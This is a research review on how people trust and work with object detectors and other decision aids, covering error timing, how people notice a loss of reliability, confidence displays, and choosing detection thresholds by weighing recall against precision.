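| Error assigned to the group | First image | Random position | Last image | No error shown |
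|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A mild error barely affected trust, whenever it happened. A severe error on the last image left trust 0.5 to 0.7 points lower than in the groups that saw no error. That is about 14 to 17 points on a 100-point scale, if the aquarium researchers converted their scores in the simplest way, compared with a fall of 35 to 40 points when their detector doubled or halved the number of boxes.

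The two groups that saw no error still differed by 0.14 points, so small differences in this table mean little. The effect of timing is also less certain than the result for a severe final error suggests. When Freel and colleagues excluded the people who saw no error, the effects of severity and timing were each still significant, but barely, and the evidence that a severe error did more damage when it came at the end weakened (p = 0.08).

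Freel and colleagues also conclude that the military participants were more sensitive to a severe late error, because only their group showed significant differences between individual conditions. The evidence for this is weak. Compared with no error, trust after a severe final error was 0.85 points lower in the military setting and 0.55 points lower in the social media setting, and a direct test found no significant difference between the settings (p = 0.58). Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people.

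Severity is a good reason to trust a system less, since one serious error can do more harm than several mild ones. An error's timing is usually not a good reason, because if the images come in random order, an error on the last image is no stronger evidence of an unreliable system than an error on the first. Late errors may lower trust more because people remember them best and see no further correct answers that might restore their trust. A late error would be more informative if the system might have changed, for example after an update or when the camera moved to a new place.

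Early errors may also have a lasting effect. *Learning From the Slips of Others* describes a "first failure effect", in which the first failure someone sees strongly influences how they deal with the system afterwards. These results are consistent with that, because the single error was always the system's first failure. Testing whether a first error does more damage than a later one would require a system that makes at least two errors.

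### Judging a detector and working with it

The railway ratings measure how bad an error seems to someone who has noticed it, while the alarm experiments measure how errors affect a user's work. That effect also depends on whether the user notices the error, how long it takes to check and how often it happens.

Participants in Müller's experiments saw each sequence without marks before they rated it, then had the original and marked images side by side, so they were likely to notice most misses. People working with a detector overlook misses more often than false boxes, as in the letter-search experiments, so misses may do less to lower their opinion of it.

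False alarms also had no consequences for the volunteers who rated them. The volunteers didn't have to stop a train or interrupt another task, so they could concentrate on what might happen on the railway, where a miss can kill someone and a false alarm usually causes a delay. False alarms affect users directly, but how much depends on the job. In the chocolate-bar experiments, false alarms did little harm, and Müller and colleagues think this was because the faults were clearly defined and easy to confirm once someone looked at them. They suggest that where the signs are ambiguous, a false mark might persuade people that something harmless is suspicious.

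The railway experiments also used equal numbers of misses and false alarms, whereas the detector in the earlier example, which looked for rare targets, made 5 misses and 95 false alarms in 1,000 images. Suppose that each miss costs 29.8 points and each false alarm 16.3, as in Experiment 2:

total cost of misses = 5 × 29.8 = 149

total cost of false alarms = 95 × 16.3 ≈ 1,549

About 91% of the lost points would come from false alarms, even though each miss loses nearly twice as many points as a false alarm. If every miss were as dangerous as the worst ones in Experiment 2, the figure would still be about 84%. The calculation is crude because it treats each image like a separate sequence and assumes that people add up errors evenly, which they don't seem to do. But it shows how a radiologist could consider a miss the worse error and still complain mostly about false alarms.

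A low opinion of a detector doesn't always lead people to use it less, and the volunteers who rated the railway detector never had to decide whether to rely on it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects of a harder task. The automation makes more errors, and people who notice them may trust it less. But people also find the task harder themselves, so they may depend on the automation more, sometimes even when they would do better alone.

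People show little sign of judging one kind of error more harshly when they can see both kinds and the consequences are similar, as in the aquarium experiment and in railway scenes far from the train. A direct test would have the same people rate a detector's output after working with it, and again after being shown all its errors. If they judged misses much more harshly only in the second rating, they had probably overlooked many of them while working.

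## Do people know how reliable a detector is, and what helps them judge it?

People often misjudge how reliable a detector is, and many don't notice when it gets worse. The remedies that researchers have tested help only a little. Telling people the false-alarm rate raised their trust but didn't improve their performance. Telling them to be sceptical left their trust unchanged and made them worse at the task. Graded alarms had no clear benefit for trust or performance. In an experiment with street scenes, hints about which boxes were doubtful made people slightly faster and more accurate. Several of the other studies used classification tasks without boxes, so their results may not carry over to object detection.

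### Sensitivity and accuracy

Besides checking whether trust or dependence changes with a detector's reliability, researchers can ask people what percentage of its answers were right and compare the estimate with the truth. These tests measure different things. Suppose that one user thinks a detector that is right 60% of the time is right 40% of the time, and puts a 90% detector at 70%. Another user puts both at 75%. The second user's estimates are closer to the truth, with an average error of 15 points instead of 20, but only the first user can tell which detector is better. The first user is sensitive to the difference but inaccurate. ("Sensitivity" here has nothing to do with d′.)

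*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both qualities, and how they depend on people's experience with an aid and on how noticeable its errors are. Statistically, these two factors should work differently. Even someone who notices every error can only estimate reliability from a sample. For a detector that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points after 20 images, 8 after 100 and 4 after 400. More experience helps, but only with errors that people notice. Someone who overlooks a third of this detector's errors will end up with an estimate of about 87%, however many images they see.

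*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. One explanation is that they expect it to be perfect, so each error they notice greatly lowers their estimate. In the letter search by Matzen and colleagues, more people underestimated the detector's reliability than overestimated it.

People's estimates of a detector's accuracy can also drift when its accuracy stays the same. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 107 people reviewed the boxes that a simulated face detector drew on photographs. The detector was right on 80% of the images in each of three rounds of 30, and its errors were a roughly even mix of false boxes and missed faces. After each round, people estimated its accuracy without having counted the errors. Their estimates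 were lower after the third round than after the first, although the effect was small. The researchers had excluded anyone who was poor at spotting the errors, so overlooked errors are unlikely to explain the drift.

Honeycutt and colleagues think obvious errors gradually lowered people's opinion of the system. When they repeated the experiment with a program that sorted textbook passages by subject, also 80% accurate throughout, people thought it was getting better. They suggest this was because the feedback people gave in that task was partly a matter of opinion, whereas a face is either there or not. The tasks also differed in other ways, but whatever the cause, a user's feeling that a detector has improved or declined is weak evidence that it has.

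In the face experiment, some people only said whether the detector was right on each image, while others also deleted and redrew the wrong boxes. According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered trust and perceived accuracy. In the detailed results, however, the groups did not differ significantly on either measure, although the difference in perceived accuracy came close to significance. People who corrected boxes rated the system's change over the session more negatively. Telling people that the detector was learning from their corrections did not significantly affect any measure.

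People's trust in a detector can fall even when it keeps behaving the same way. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 military personnel who searched sonar images of the seabed during more than 24 hours without sleep. A system highlighted possible targets, with some misses and false alarms, and behaved the same way in every session. People's accuracy with the system held up, but they came to trust it less, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Tiredness is the likely cause, but by the later sessions people had also seen more of the system's errors.

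### Noticing that a detector has become less reliable

To test whether people track reliability, experimenters usually change it without telling participants. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, people classified ships with an aid that was 90% accurate for one group and 60% accurate for another. After 40 decisions, it became 75% accurate for both. If people judged only the aid's recent performance, the two groups' estimates of its accuracy should have converged. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues used a similar design with 300 colour-identification trials. Trust did not always follow reliability, and it recovered poorly when the automation was unreliable at first.

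In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated how far an aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. Sixty people checked an aid's decisions about scratches on smartphone screens. They first learned how reliable the aid normally was, then worked through 100 more cases and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had become worse. Its reliability started at 75% or 90%, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. The table gives the drop in reliability at which half of the reports would have come in by a given point.

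| Cases checked | Loss needed, starting at 75% | Loss needed, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2 points | 15.7 points |
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 cases are extrapolations, since no aid lost more than 10 points. The differences between the two starting levels were statistically reliable only from 80 cases onward. Tan and colleagues conclude that an aid with a good record has to decline further before people report the decline.

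This could be taken to mean that people are worse at monitoring a good aid, but the published model suggests the opposite. After 100 cases, it gives these chances that a typical participant had pressed the button:

| Actual loss | Starting at 75% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the 75% aid, nearly a third of participants would report a decline that hadn't happened. Their low threshold came partly from being quick to press the button. People distinguished a real decline from none much better with the 90% aid. This makes sense because a 10-point loss in reliability doubles that aid's errors, from 10 to 20 in 100, but raises the 75% aid's errors by only 40%, from 25 to 35.

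These people knew that the aid might decline, and watching for it was part of their job. Physicians and final-year medical students who had no such instruction did much worse in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). The 48 participants, 18 of them students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The task used only sounds, so participants had no images to search and saw no detection boxes.

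Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03. Afterwards, six of the 48 people (12.5%) said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Yet in the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, people still classified 58% of the recordings correctly, so they must have rejected more than half of the advice. People can apparently disagree with an aid most of the time without concluding that it has broken down.

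A rough calculation shows why the decline was hard to notice. Without feedback, a person's main evidence about an adviser is how often the two of them agree. If the person is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability r, there are only two possible answers and their errors are independent, then:

chance of agreeing = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Someone who is right 80% of the time would agree with the AI on about 7.4 of the first ten recordings, then on 5.6, 5 and 2 in the next three blocks of ten. The early drops are easy to mistake for chance. The last is too large for that, but it doesn't show whether the person or the AI is wrong, and the physicians seem to have blamed themselves. Those who answered before seeing the advice became less confident in their first answers over the session, although those answers did not become less accurate. The announced 96% may have encouraged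 this, as may the last block, in which the researchers deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different recording.

The same formula gives another reason why people underestimate good aids. A person who is right 80% of the time and treats every disagreement as the aid's mistake would estimate the accuracy of a 90% accurate aid at 74%. This should matter less for false boxes, since people can often see at once whether a box is wrong.

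Answering before seeing the advice did not help physicians resist bad advice, although Schlicker and colleagues had hoped it would. In the last block, physicians who answered first got 52% right after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for those who saw it at the start. By contrast, students in Kunar's study missed fewer masses on mammograms when the boxes appeared after they had given a first answer. One possible reason is that an early box can keep people from searching the rest of an image, whereas a physician hears the whole recording either way.

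If users can't be relied on to notice when a detector becomes less accurate, someone else has to check. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to do this because they can monitor a system's results across many patients. Tan and colleagues recommend showing users a summary of the aid's recent performance, so that they don't dismiss scattered errors as isolated events. This is sensible, but someone must first establish which of the aid's answers were right.

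### Telling people about the errors

The simplest remedy is to tell people what errors to expect. In their mine-detection experiment, Knocton and colleagues told some participants the detector's false-alarm rate before each block, and whether that rate was high or low. They told the others only that the system was imperfect and that its settings could change.

The informed group trusted the detector more (p = 0.040) but was no better at telling mines from other objects. The uninformed group was more willing to report a mine when the detector's false-alarm rate was higher, while the informed group's willingness stayed about the same.

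The detector didn't help much in either case. Averaged over both groups, people were right on 81% of the images with the low false-alarm setting and 82% with the high one. They scored 84% in their second block without the detector, and the detector alone would have scored 83%. More trust in a detector is of little use if it doesn't improve the result, though these participants were novices who were still learning the task during the experiment.

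The script also mistakenly doubled the false alarm rate. It said that there would be a false alarm on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but these were percentages of the images without a mine, which were only half of the images. The true shares were 12% and 6%. People still trusted the detector more after hearing the inflated figures, perhaps because they were reassured that somebody had measured its errors and was open about them, whatever the figure.

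Even users who know the correct false-alarm rate can't judge from it alone how far to believe a mark, because that also depends on how common mines are. Most marks in this experiment were right, but if only one image in 100 had contained a mine, about 6% of the marks would have been right with the low setting and 4% with the high one. Telling people what share of marks is correct where they work would probably be more useful, but Knocton and colleagues did not test this.

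A cruder remedy is to tell people to be wary. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this with 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online. The tasks were image classification, not detection. Some people sorted unfamiliar geometric shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone, then in a later session received advice from a supposed AI, which became much less accurate for part of that session. One group was told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, while the other received neutral information.

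The sceptical instruction made performance worse and didn't change how much people said they trusted or distrusted the AI. In both groups, trust rose and distrust fell after the quality of the advice declined, the opposite of what Peters and Scharlau had predicted.

The reason may be that general suspicion leads people to reject good advice as well as bad. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice gives a correct answer, but rejecting right advice gives an error. If an aid is right 80% of the time and a person who would otherwise have followed it rejects 10% of its advice at random, their accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. Scepticism improves accuracy only if more than half of the extra rejections are of wrong advice, which requires some ability to tell wrong advice from right.

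This may also be why a general warning about errors helped in the letter search by Matzen and colleagues. Anyone who looked closely at a marked letter could see whether it was a T, but a close look doesn't show as clearly whether a convincing photograph is fake. For object detectors, then, a warning seems most likely to work when people can easily recognise the objects once they look at them.

### Graded alarms

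Graded alarms are meant to show people which of a detector's marks to doubt, which a warning about the detector as a whole can't do. They separate confident judgements from uncertain ones. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested them in a simulated subway checkpoint where students looked for knives, guns, scissors and cutters. The system marked whatever it found with a red rectangle. In one part of the study, it displayed only "Danger" or "Safe". In another, it could also display "Warning" or "Possible safe". Each student used a system that was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of the bags, and knew its accuracy.

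The next table shows how often bags with each message contained a forbidden item, calculated from Zhou's settings. The number in brackets is how many bags per 100 received that message.

| Message | 70% system | 80% system | 90% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two messages:** "Danger" | 50% (42) | 63% (38) | 79% (34) |
| "Safe" | 16% (58) | 10% (62) | 5% (66) |
| **Four messages:** "Danger" | 69% (13) | 77% (22) | 89% (27) |
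| "Warning" | 41% (29) | 44% (16) | 43% (7) |
| "Possible safe" | 20% (35) | 20% (20) | 22% (9) |
| "Safe" | 9% (23) | 5% (42) | 2% (57) |

The extra messages should therefore help most with the 70% system, where 64 of every 100 bags received one, and matter little with the 90% system, where only 16 did. Zhou found no significant difference between the two formats at 70% or 80%, but at 90% students did significantly worse with four messages. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.87, below the 2.56 the system would have achieved alone, whereas with two messages they beat the system by about 11%.

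The format seems unlikely to have lowered performance so much by itself, because someone who guessed on the 16 uncertain bags and followed the system on the others would still have reached a d′ of about 2.4. The students must also have made mistakes on bags with clear messages, or perhaps a few did badly for other reasons. Each reliability group had only six people. Zhou recruited 21 people and analysed data from 18, but explains only one exclusion, that of a student who had scored below the system. Excluding people for that reason also makes the combined performance of student and system look better than it was.

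Trust didn't clearly depend on the format either. The students rated five aspects of trust for each format and for a third one, which hid the bags that the system judged safe. Only one of the 15 comparisons was significant. Perceived reliability differed between the formats at the 90% level, where the third format was rated highest. With 15 tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. Zhou recommends matching the format to the system's reliability, but the experiment is too small to support that.

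### Confidence scores

Detectors already calculate a confidence score for every box, so showing it would cost developers little. Most of the experiments on confidence displays, however, concern classification or advice about a whole case. Their results are mixed:

- *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested a decision aid for breast cancer care. When the AI showed low confidence, people trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. High confidence raised trust slightly but also slightly reduced performance, probably because people relied on the AI too much.
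- In *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interfaces for high-stakes decisions, showing the AI's confidence significantly improved performance but did not significantly raise trust.
- *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's performance, but did not by themselves improve the decisions that people and model reached together. It also describes an experiment in which people did better when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been.

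People can learn from a low score that the AI may be wrong, but this improves the result only if they can do better themselves. If a blurred shape is as hard to identify for the user as for the detector, the user may rightly lose trust in the box and still have no better answer. That would explain how a display can improve calibration without improving performance.

Confidence scores also have to match the system's accuracy. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, concludes that confidence displays change when people rely on a system, rather than simply raising or lowering trust. If the stated confidence doesn't match the accuracy, people tend to rely on the system too much or lose trust in it. The review found no direct comparison of different ways to show confidence, such as numbers and words, so there is little basis for recommending one design.

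The closest evidence for object detection comes from the street-scene experiment, in which some of the people correcting boxes saw cues showing how uncertain the detector was about a box's position. They worked 7.2% faster than people without the cues, and the average IoU of their finished boxes was 0.7 percentage points higher. People without cues improved the boxes by 1.4 points, so the cues increased the improvement by about half. The benefit was larger on difficult images. The cues directed people's attention to the boxes that most needed correcting, but did not seem to make the work less demanding overall.

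These people could act on a cue by moving the edge of a box until it fitted, which is easier than deciding whether a doubtful heart sound is abnormal. Such cues can't help with objects the detector has missed, because those objects have no box. A user who sees high scores on every box might even conclude that the whole image is labelled correctly.

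## Should a detector for human use favour recall or precision?

A detector should usually favour recall if someone will check its boxes carefully, because people can delete a false box more quickly and reliably than they can find an unmarked object. It should favour precision if users don't check, if most images are empty or if the false boxes look convincing. The best direct evidence, a large experiment on video annotation, supports favouring recall, although the two systems it compared differed in more than their thresholds.

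### What the confidence threshold trades

Developers can shift the balance between recall and precision by moving the confidence threshold, without retraining the detector. A lower threshold keeps more low-confidence detections, which reduces misses but adds false alarms.

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a detector's threshold so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects in road images on average. At that setting, the detector produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and 43 to 117 at night. With the threshold close to zero, it still missed 11% to 18% of the objects.

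De Witte and colleagues recommend optimising F1, which in terms of counts is:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

A false positive adds as much to the bottom of this fraction as a false negative does, even if the user can delete the false box in a second and would never have found the missing object. Islam and Miller (2026), in *Adapting Frozen Promptable Segmenters to User-Defined Taxonomies via Few-Shot Proposal Learning*, point out that F1 therefore assumes that deleting a false box costs as much as drawing a missing one. If the costs differ, a developer can use a weighted version:

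F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + FP + β² × FN), where β = √(cost of drawing / cost of deleting)

Taylor and colleagues state the trade more directly. Let λ be the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and p the probability that a box surrounds a real object. Keeping the box adds 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it adds p misses. The detector should therefore keep the box if:

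p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

For their detector, maximising F1 amounted to setting λ at about 1.8, not the equal weighting that Islam and Miller describe, because losing a correct box also reduces the numerator of F1. At the best threshold, the implied λ is 2/F1 − 1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and rises as the detector gets worse. So F1 slightly favours recall, but the amount depends on the detector and not on what the user can repair.

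### An example with 100 objects

Suppose a set of images contains 100 objects and a developer is choosing between two thresholds. The user then removes 95% of the false boxes and finds half of the missed objects, though these rates are only illustrative.

| | Setting A (low threshold) | Setting B (high threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 90 | 70 |
| False boxes | 60 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.93 |
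| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| False boxes left after checking | 3 | 0.25 |
| Missed objects left after checking | 5 | 15 |
| Total errors left | 8 | 15.25 |

Setting B has the higher F1, but it leaves almost twice as many errors in the finished work. After the user's corrections, F1 would be 0.96 for setting A and 0.92 for setting B.

Moving from B to A finds 20 more objects but adds 55 false boxes, or 2.75 for each extra object. At these catch rates, on average half of all misses and one in twenty false boxes remain as errors. Avoiding one miss therefore justifies accepting up to ten false boxes, so the detector should show any box with at least a 9% chance of being right.

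### When the answer reverses

With f for the share of false boxes that the user removes and m for the share of missed objects that the user finds, setting A leaves fewer errors only if:

55 × (1 − f) < 20 × (1 − m)

A user who has stopped checking leaves 70 errors with A and 35 with B. At the catch rates measured in the letter-search experiments, which detector leaves fewer errors depends on how careful the worker is. The careful workers, who at best caught 97% of false alarms and 67% of misses, would leave about 5 errors with A and 10 with B. The less careful workers, who caught 43% of false alarms and 26% of misses, would leave about 42 with A and 25 with B.

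People also check less when corrections take effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. A developer who lowers the threshold should therefore make deleting a box as easy as possible.

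Time pressure can favour either recall or precision. Someone who has time to check every box but not to search for unmarked objects would leave 13 errors with A and about 30 with B, which strengthens the case for recall. But someone who has time to check only 30 boxes would leave about 59 errors with A and 33 with B.

Empty images favour precision because a detector can draw false boxes in them but has no objects to miss. Suppose the 100 objects are in 100 images and false boxes are equally common in all images. If another 900 empty images were added, setting A would draw 600 false boxes in total and setting B would draw 50. At the original catch rates, A would leave 35 errors and B 17.5. The two settings would leave the same number of errors at about 360 images in total.

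Frequent false alarms can also make people less willing to act on correct marks. If users of setting B wrongly delete 5% of the correct boxes, they leave about 19 errors. Users of setting A would leave more errors than that if the false boxes made them suspicious enough to delete more than 12% of the correct ones.

Finally, some false marks are hard to recognise. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested AI help for experts who mark arousals, or brief awakenings, in sleep recordings. It reports that the help raised the experts' recall but lowered their precision, so their F1 did not improve on average. A developer can't count on users to remove 95% of false marks when even experts find them plausible.

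### The cost of errors and the cost of fixing them

Counting the remaining errors ignores how serious they are and how long the corrections take. *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection* (2024) deals with seriousness by giving misses and false detections separate costs, but it leaves out the user's work. A fuller formula, with every cost in seconds of a person's time, is:

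cost of errors left = M × (1 − m) × E_M + F × (1 − f) × E_F

cost of correcting = M × m × T_draw + B × T_check + T_search

total cost = cost of errors left + cost of correcting

M is the number of missed objects, F the number of false boxes and B the number of all boxes. E_M is the harm from one uncorrected miss, and E_F the harm from one uncorrected false box. T_draw is the time to draw a missing box, T_check the time to check a box and delete it if necessary, and T_search the time spent looking for unmarked objects.

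Adhikari, Peltomäki and colleagues (2018), in *Faster Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection in Indoor Scenes*, estimated the work more simply, using recall to predict how many boxes a person must add and precision to predict how many to remove. In their timing test, a correction took 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 10.15 seconds to draw a box from scratch. But the 5.2-second average combines additions and removals, and they note that removing a box is very fast.

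Islam and Miller cite studies that timed checking and drawing separately. The next table applies two pairs of these timings to the 100 objects, keeping the original catch rates and leaving out search time.

| Time to check a box / draw a box | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 seconds / 26 seconds | 370 seconds | 510 seconds |
| 3.5 seconds / 7.4 seconds | 562 seconds | 374 seconds |

With setting A, the user has 75 more boxes to check and 10 fewer to draw, so A saves time only if drawing a box takes more than 7.5 times as long as checking one. With the timings in the bottom row, A takes about three minutes longer but leaves seven fewer errors, which is worthwhile if preventing an error justifies spending more than 26 seconds. Preventing a missed tumour obviously justifies that, but correcting a rough fish count by one may not.

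### Professional annotators with two kinds of AI

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studied the choice between recall and precision with 78 professional annotators, who drew boxes around faces in 30-second videos so that software could blur the faces. Recall mattered more than precision in this task because missing a face in a single frame can reveal a person's identity.

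One group of 26 worked without AI. A second group of 26 corrected the boxes of a "restrained" AI, which used only detections with a confidence of at least 0.8. The third group of 26 worked with a "zealous" AI, which accepted detections with a confidence as low as 0.01, then removed duplicates and any face tracked for fewer than ten consecutive frames. Both AIs used the same face detector.

False boxes took much less work to fix than missing ones. An annotator could delete a false box from the whole video with two clicks. To add a missing face, they had to draw a box and adjust it across many of the 900 frames. Some wrong boxes also took a lot of work, especially ones that followed a real face badly and might need adjusting in every frame. In pilot studies, annotators had spent most of their time on a small fraction of the AI's boxes, mainly tiny, duplicate or short-lived ones.

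| | No AI | Restrained AI | Zealous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the AI alone | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 after the annotator's work | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Hours per video | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Users of the zealous AI finished 20% sooner than users of the restrained AI and reached practically the same F1, even though the zealous AI's own F1 was lower. Their recall was also significantly higher, so their precision was presumably a little lower, which is a good trade-off when the aim is to hide every face. The time saving came from videos with two or more faces to follow. The three groups took similar amounts of time on videos with only about one face.

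This fits the 100-object example well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. The two AIs also used different software to follow faces from frame to frame. Xu and colleagues had designed the zealous AI's version to be easy to correct, so some of that AI's advantage may have come from tidier boxes. The researchers also seem to have treated every video as independent, although each person annotated 24 of them in this part of the study, so the differences are less certain than the p-values suggest.

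The annotators then labelled 12 more videos without AI. Those who had used the restrained AI were now slower than both other groups and had lower recall than those who had used the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that the restrained AI's users had come to see its incomplete boxes as good enough.

The surveys don't show which AI people preferred, because nobody used both. Both AI groups said at first that the AI made the work easier than doing it by hand. After the second part, they preferred the manual method in several respects, even though they had been faster with the AI. They may have favoured whichever method they had used last. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier study of two scheduling assistants, each 50% accurate, in which people found false positives more acceptable than false negatives.

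### When people do worse than the aid alone

In the face study, both groups that had help from the AI did better than the AI alone or unaided people. In Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues' study, people who corrected the detector's boxes on street scenes also improved slightly on its results. But in many alarm experiments, people with an aid do worse than the aid alone.

In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort products by the length of bars in a picture. Half of the products were faulty, but the bar lengths of good and faulty products overlapped. A good aid gave the right advice 90% of the time and a poor one 70%. Half of the students learned after each decision whether they had been right. The table gives sensitivity (d′).

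| | Aid alone | Students alone | Together, without feedback | Together, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good aid | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Poor aid | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Someone with no bias towards either answer is right about 90% of the time at a d′ of 2.6, and about 84% at 2.0. Students who used the good aid without feedback therefore lost most of its benefit by overruling it too often. With feedback they nearly matched it, although they didn't report trusting it more. The poor aid made students perform worse than they had alone, and feedback didn't help.

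Wiczorek and Meyer doubt that overconfidence explains this, since students who were more confident in their own ability relied on the aid no less than others did. They think people treat the aid as a teammate and so feel they should contribute something themselves and take some of its advice, however good or bad it is.

A person and an aid working together can outperform the better of the two only if they tend to make different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats overlapping errors as a central limit on team performance. If the students' errors were unrelated to the aid's, they could have been right about 92% of the time by making the best use of the good aid's advice. Even the poor aid could have raised their accuracy slightly, from about 81% to 84%, if they had followed it only when they were unsure.

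The annotators probably did better because they could see whether a box contained a face, while a student looking at an ambiguous bar had no such check. The extra boxes from a lower threshold help if users can recognise the correct ones, but users who can't will reject some of the objects it found. A detector may also miss the same small or hidden objects that people overlook, in which case users would find fewer than half of its misses. That would strengthen the case for recall if a lower threshold finds those objects.

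### Tuning the system for joint performance

Some recent work tries to optimise the final result instead of the detector's own score. Islam and Miller developed a tool that outlines and classifies objects and can set a separate threshold for each class to minimise the annotator's expected effort. They counted every action of a simulated annotator, treating a check or a change of class as a tenth of the work of drawing an object, and an outline correction as half.

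One of their comparisons shows that F1 can be a poor predictor of effort. In images of eight similar-looking types of cell, the program Cellpose outlined most of the cells, and the researchers gave every outline the most common label. This gave an F1 of only 0.053 but took 37% of the effort of drawing everything by hand. When they used Cellpose's suggestions with their own classifier, F1 rose to 0.338, but the effort rose to 67%. The classifier had rejected some real cells, which the annotator would have to draw again, whereas a wrong label takes only a click to change. Cellpose had probably seen these images in training, so it may do worse on new ones, but the mismatch between F1 and effort doesn't depend on that.

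Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, trained image classifiers to maximise the combined accuracy of the user and the AI. Their simulated users kept their own answers when they were confident. The more often the AI disagreed with those answers, the less likely the users were to follow it when they were unsure.

| AI system | AI alone | Simulated user with AI |
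|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialised models, using the more confident one | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Users alone were right 65.1% of the time. Training the AI for joint accuracy made it less accurate on its own but made the team slightly more accurate. The pair of specialised models gave the best joint result, partly because it was more accurate on its own, but users made its answers worse by more than seven points.

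Developers can also use two thresholds instead of one. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a system that accepts cases above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. If the person can review only a fixed number of cases, the best ones to send are those with a probability closest to 50%. This rule assumes that reviewers remove every false positive they see and that false positives and false negatives matter equally.

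*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for reviewers who make mistakes. With q for the probability that an item is correct, r for the chance that it is still wrong after review, c for the cost of a review and L for the cost of an error, a review is worthwhile if:

q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose that checking a box takes 3.5 seconds, that 5% of boxes are still wrong after a check, and that an error is as bad as losing 35 seconds. Under the rule, a person should then check only the boxes with less than an 85% chance of being right. If an error is as bad as losing 350 seconds, the limit rises to 94%. The rule doesn't cover objects the detector missed, so someone still has to decide how long to spend searching for them.
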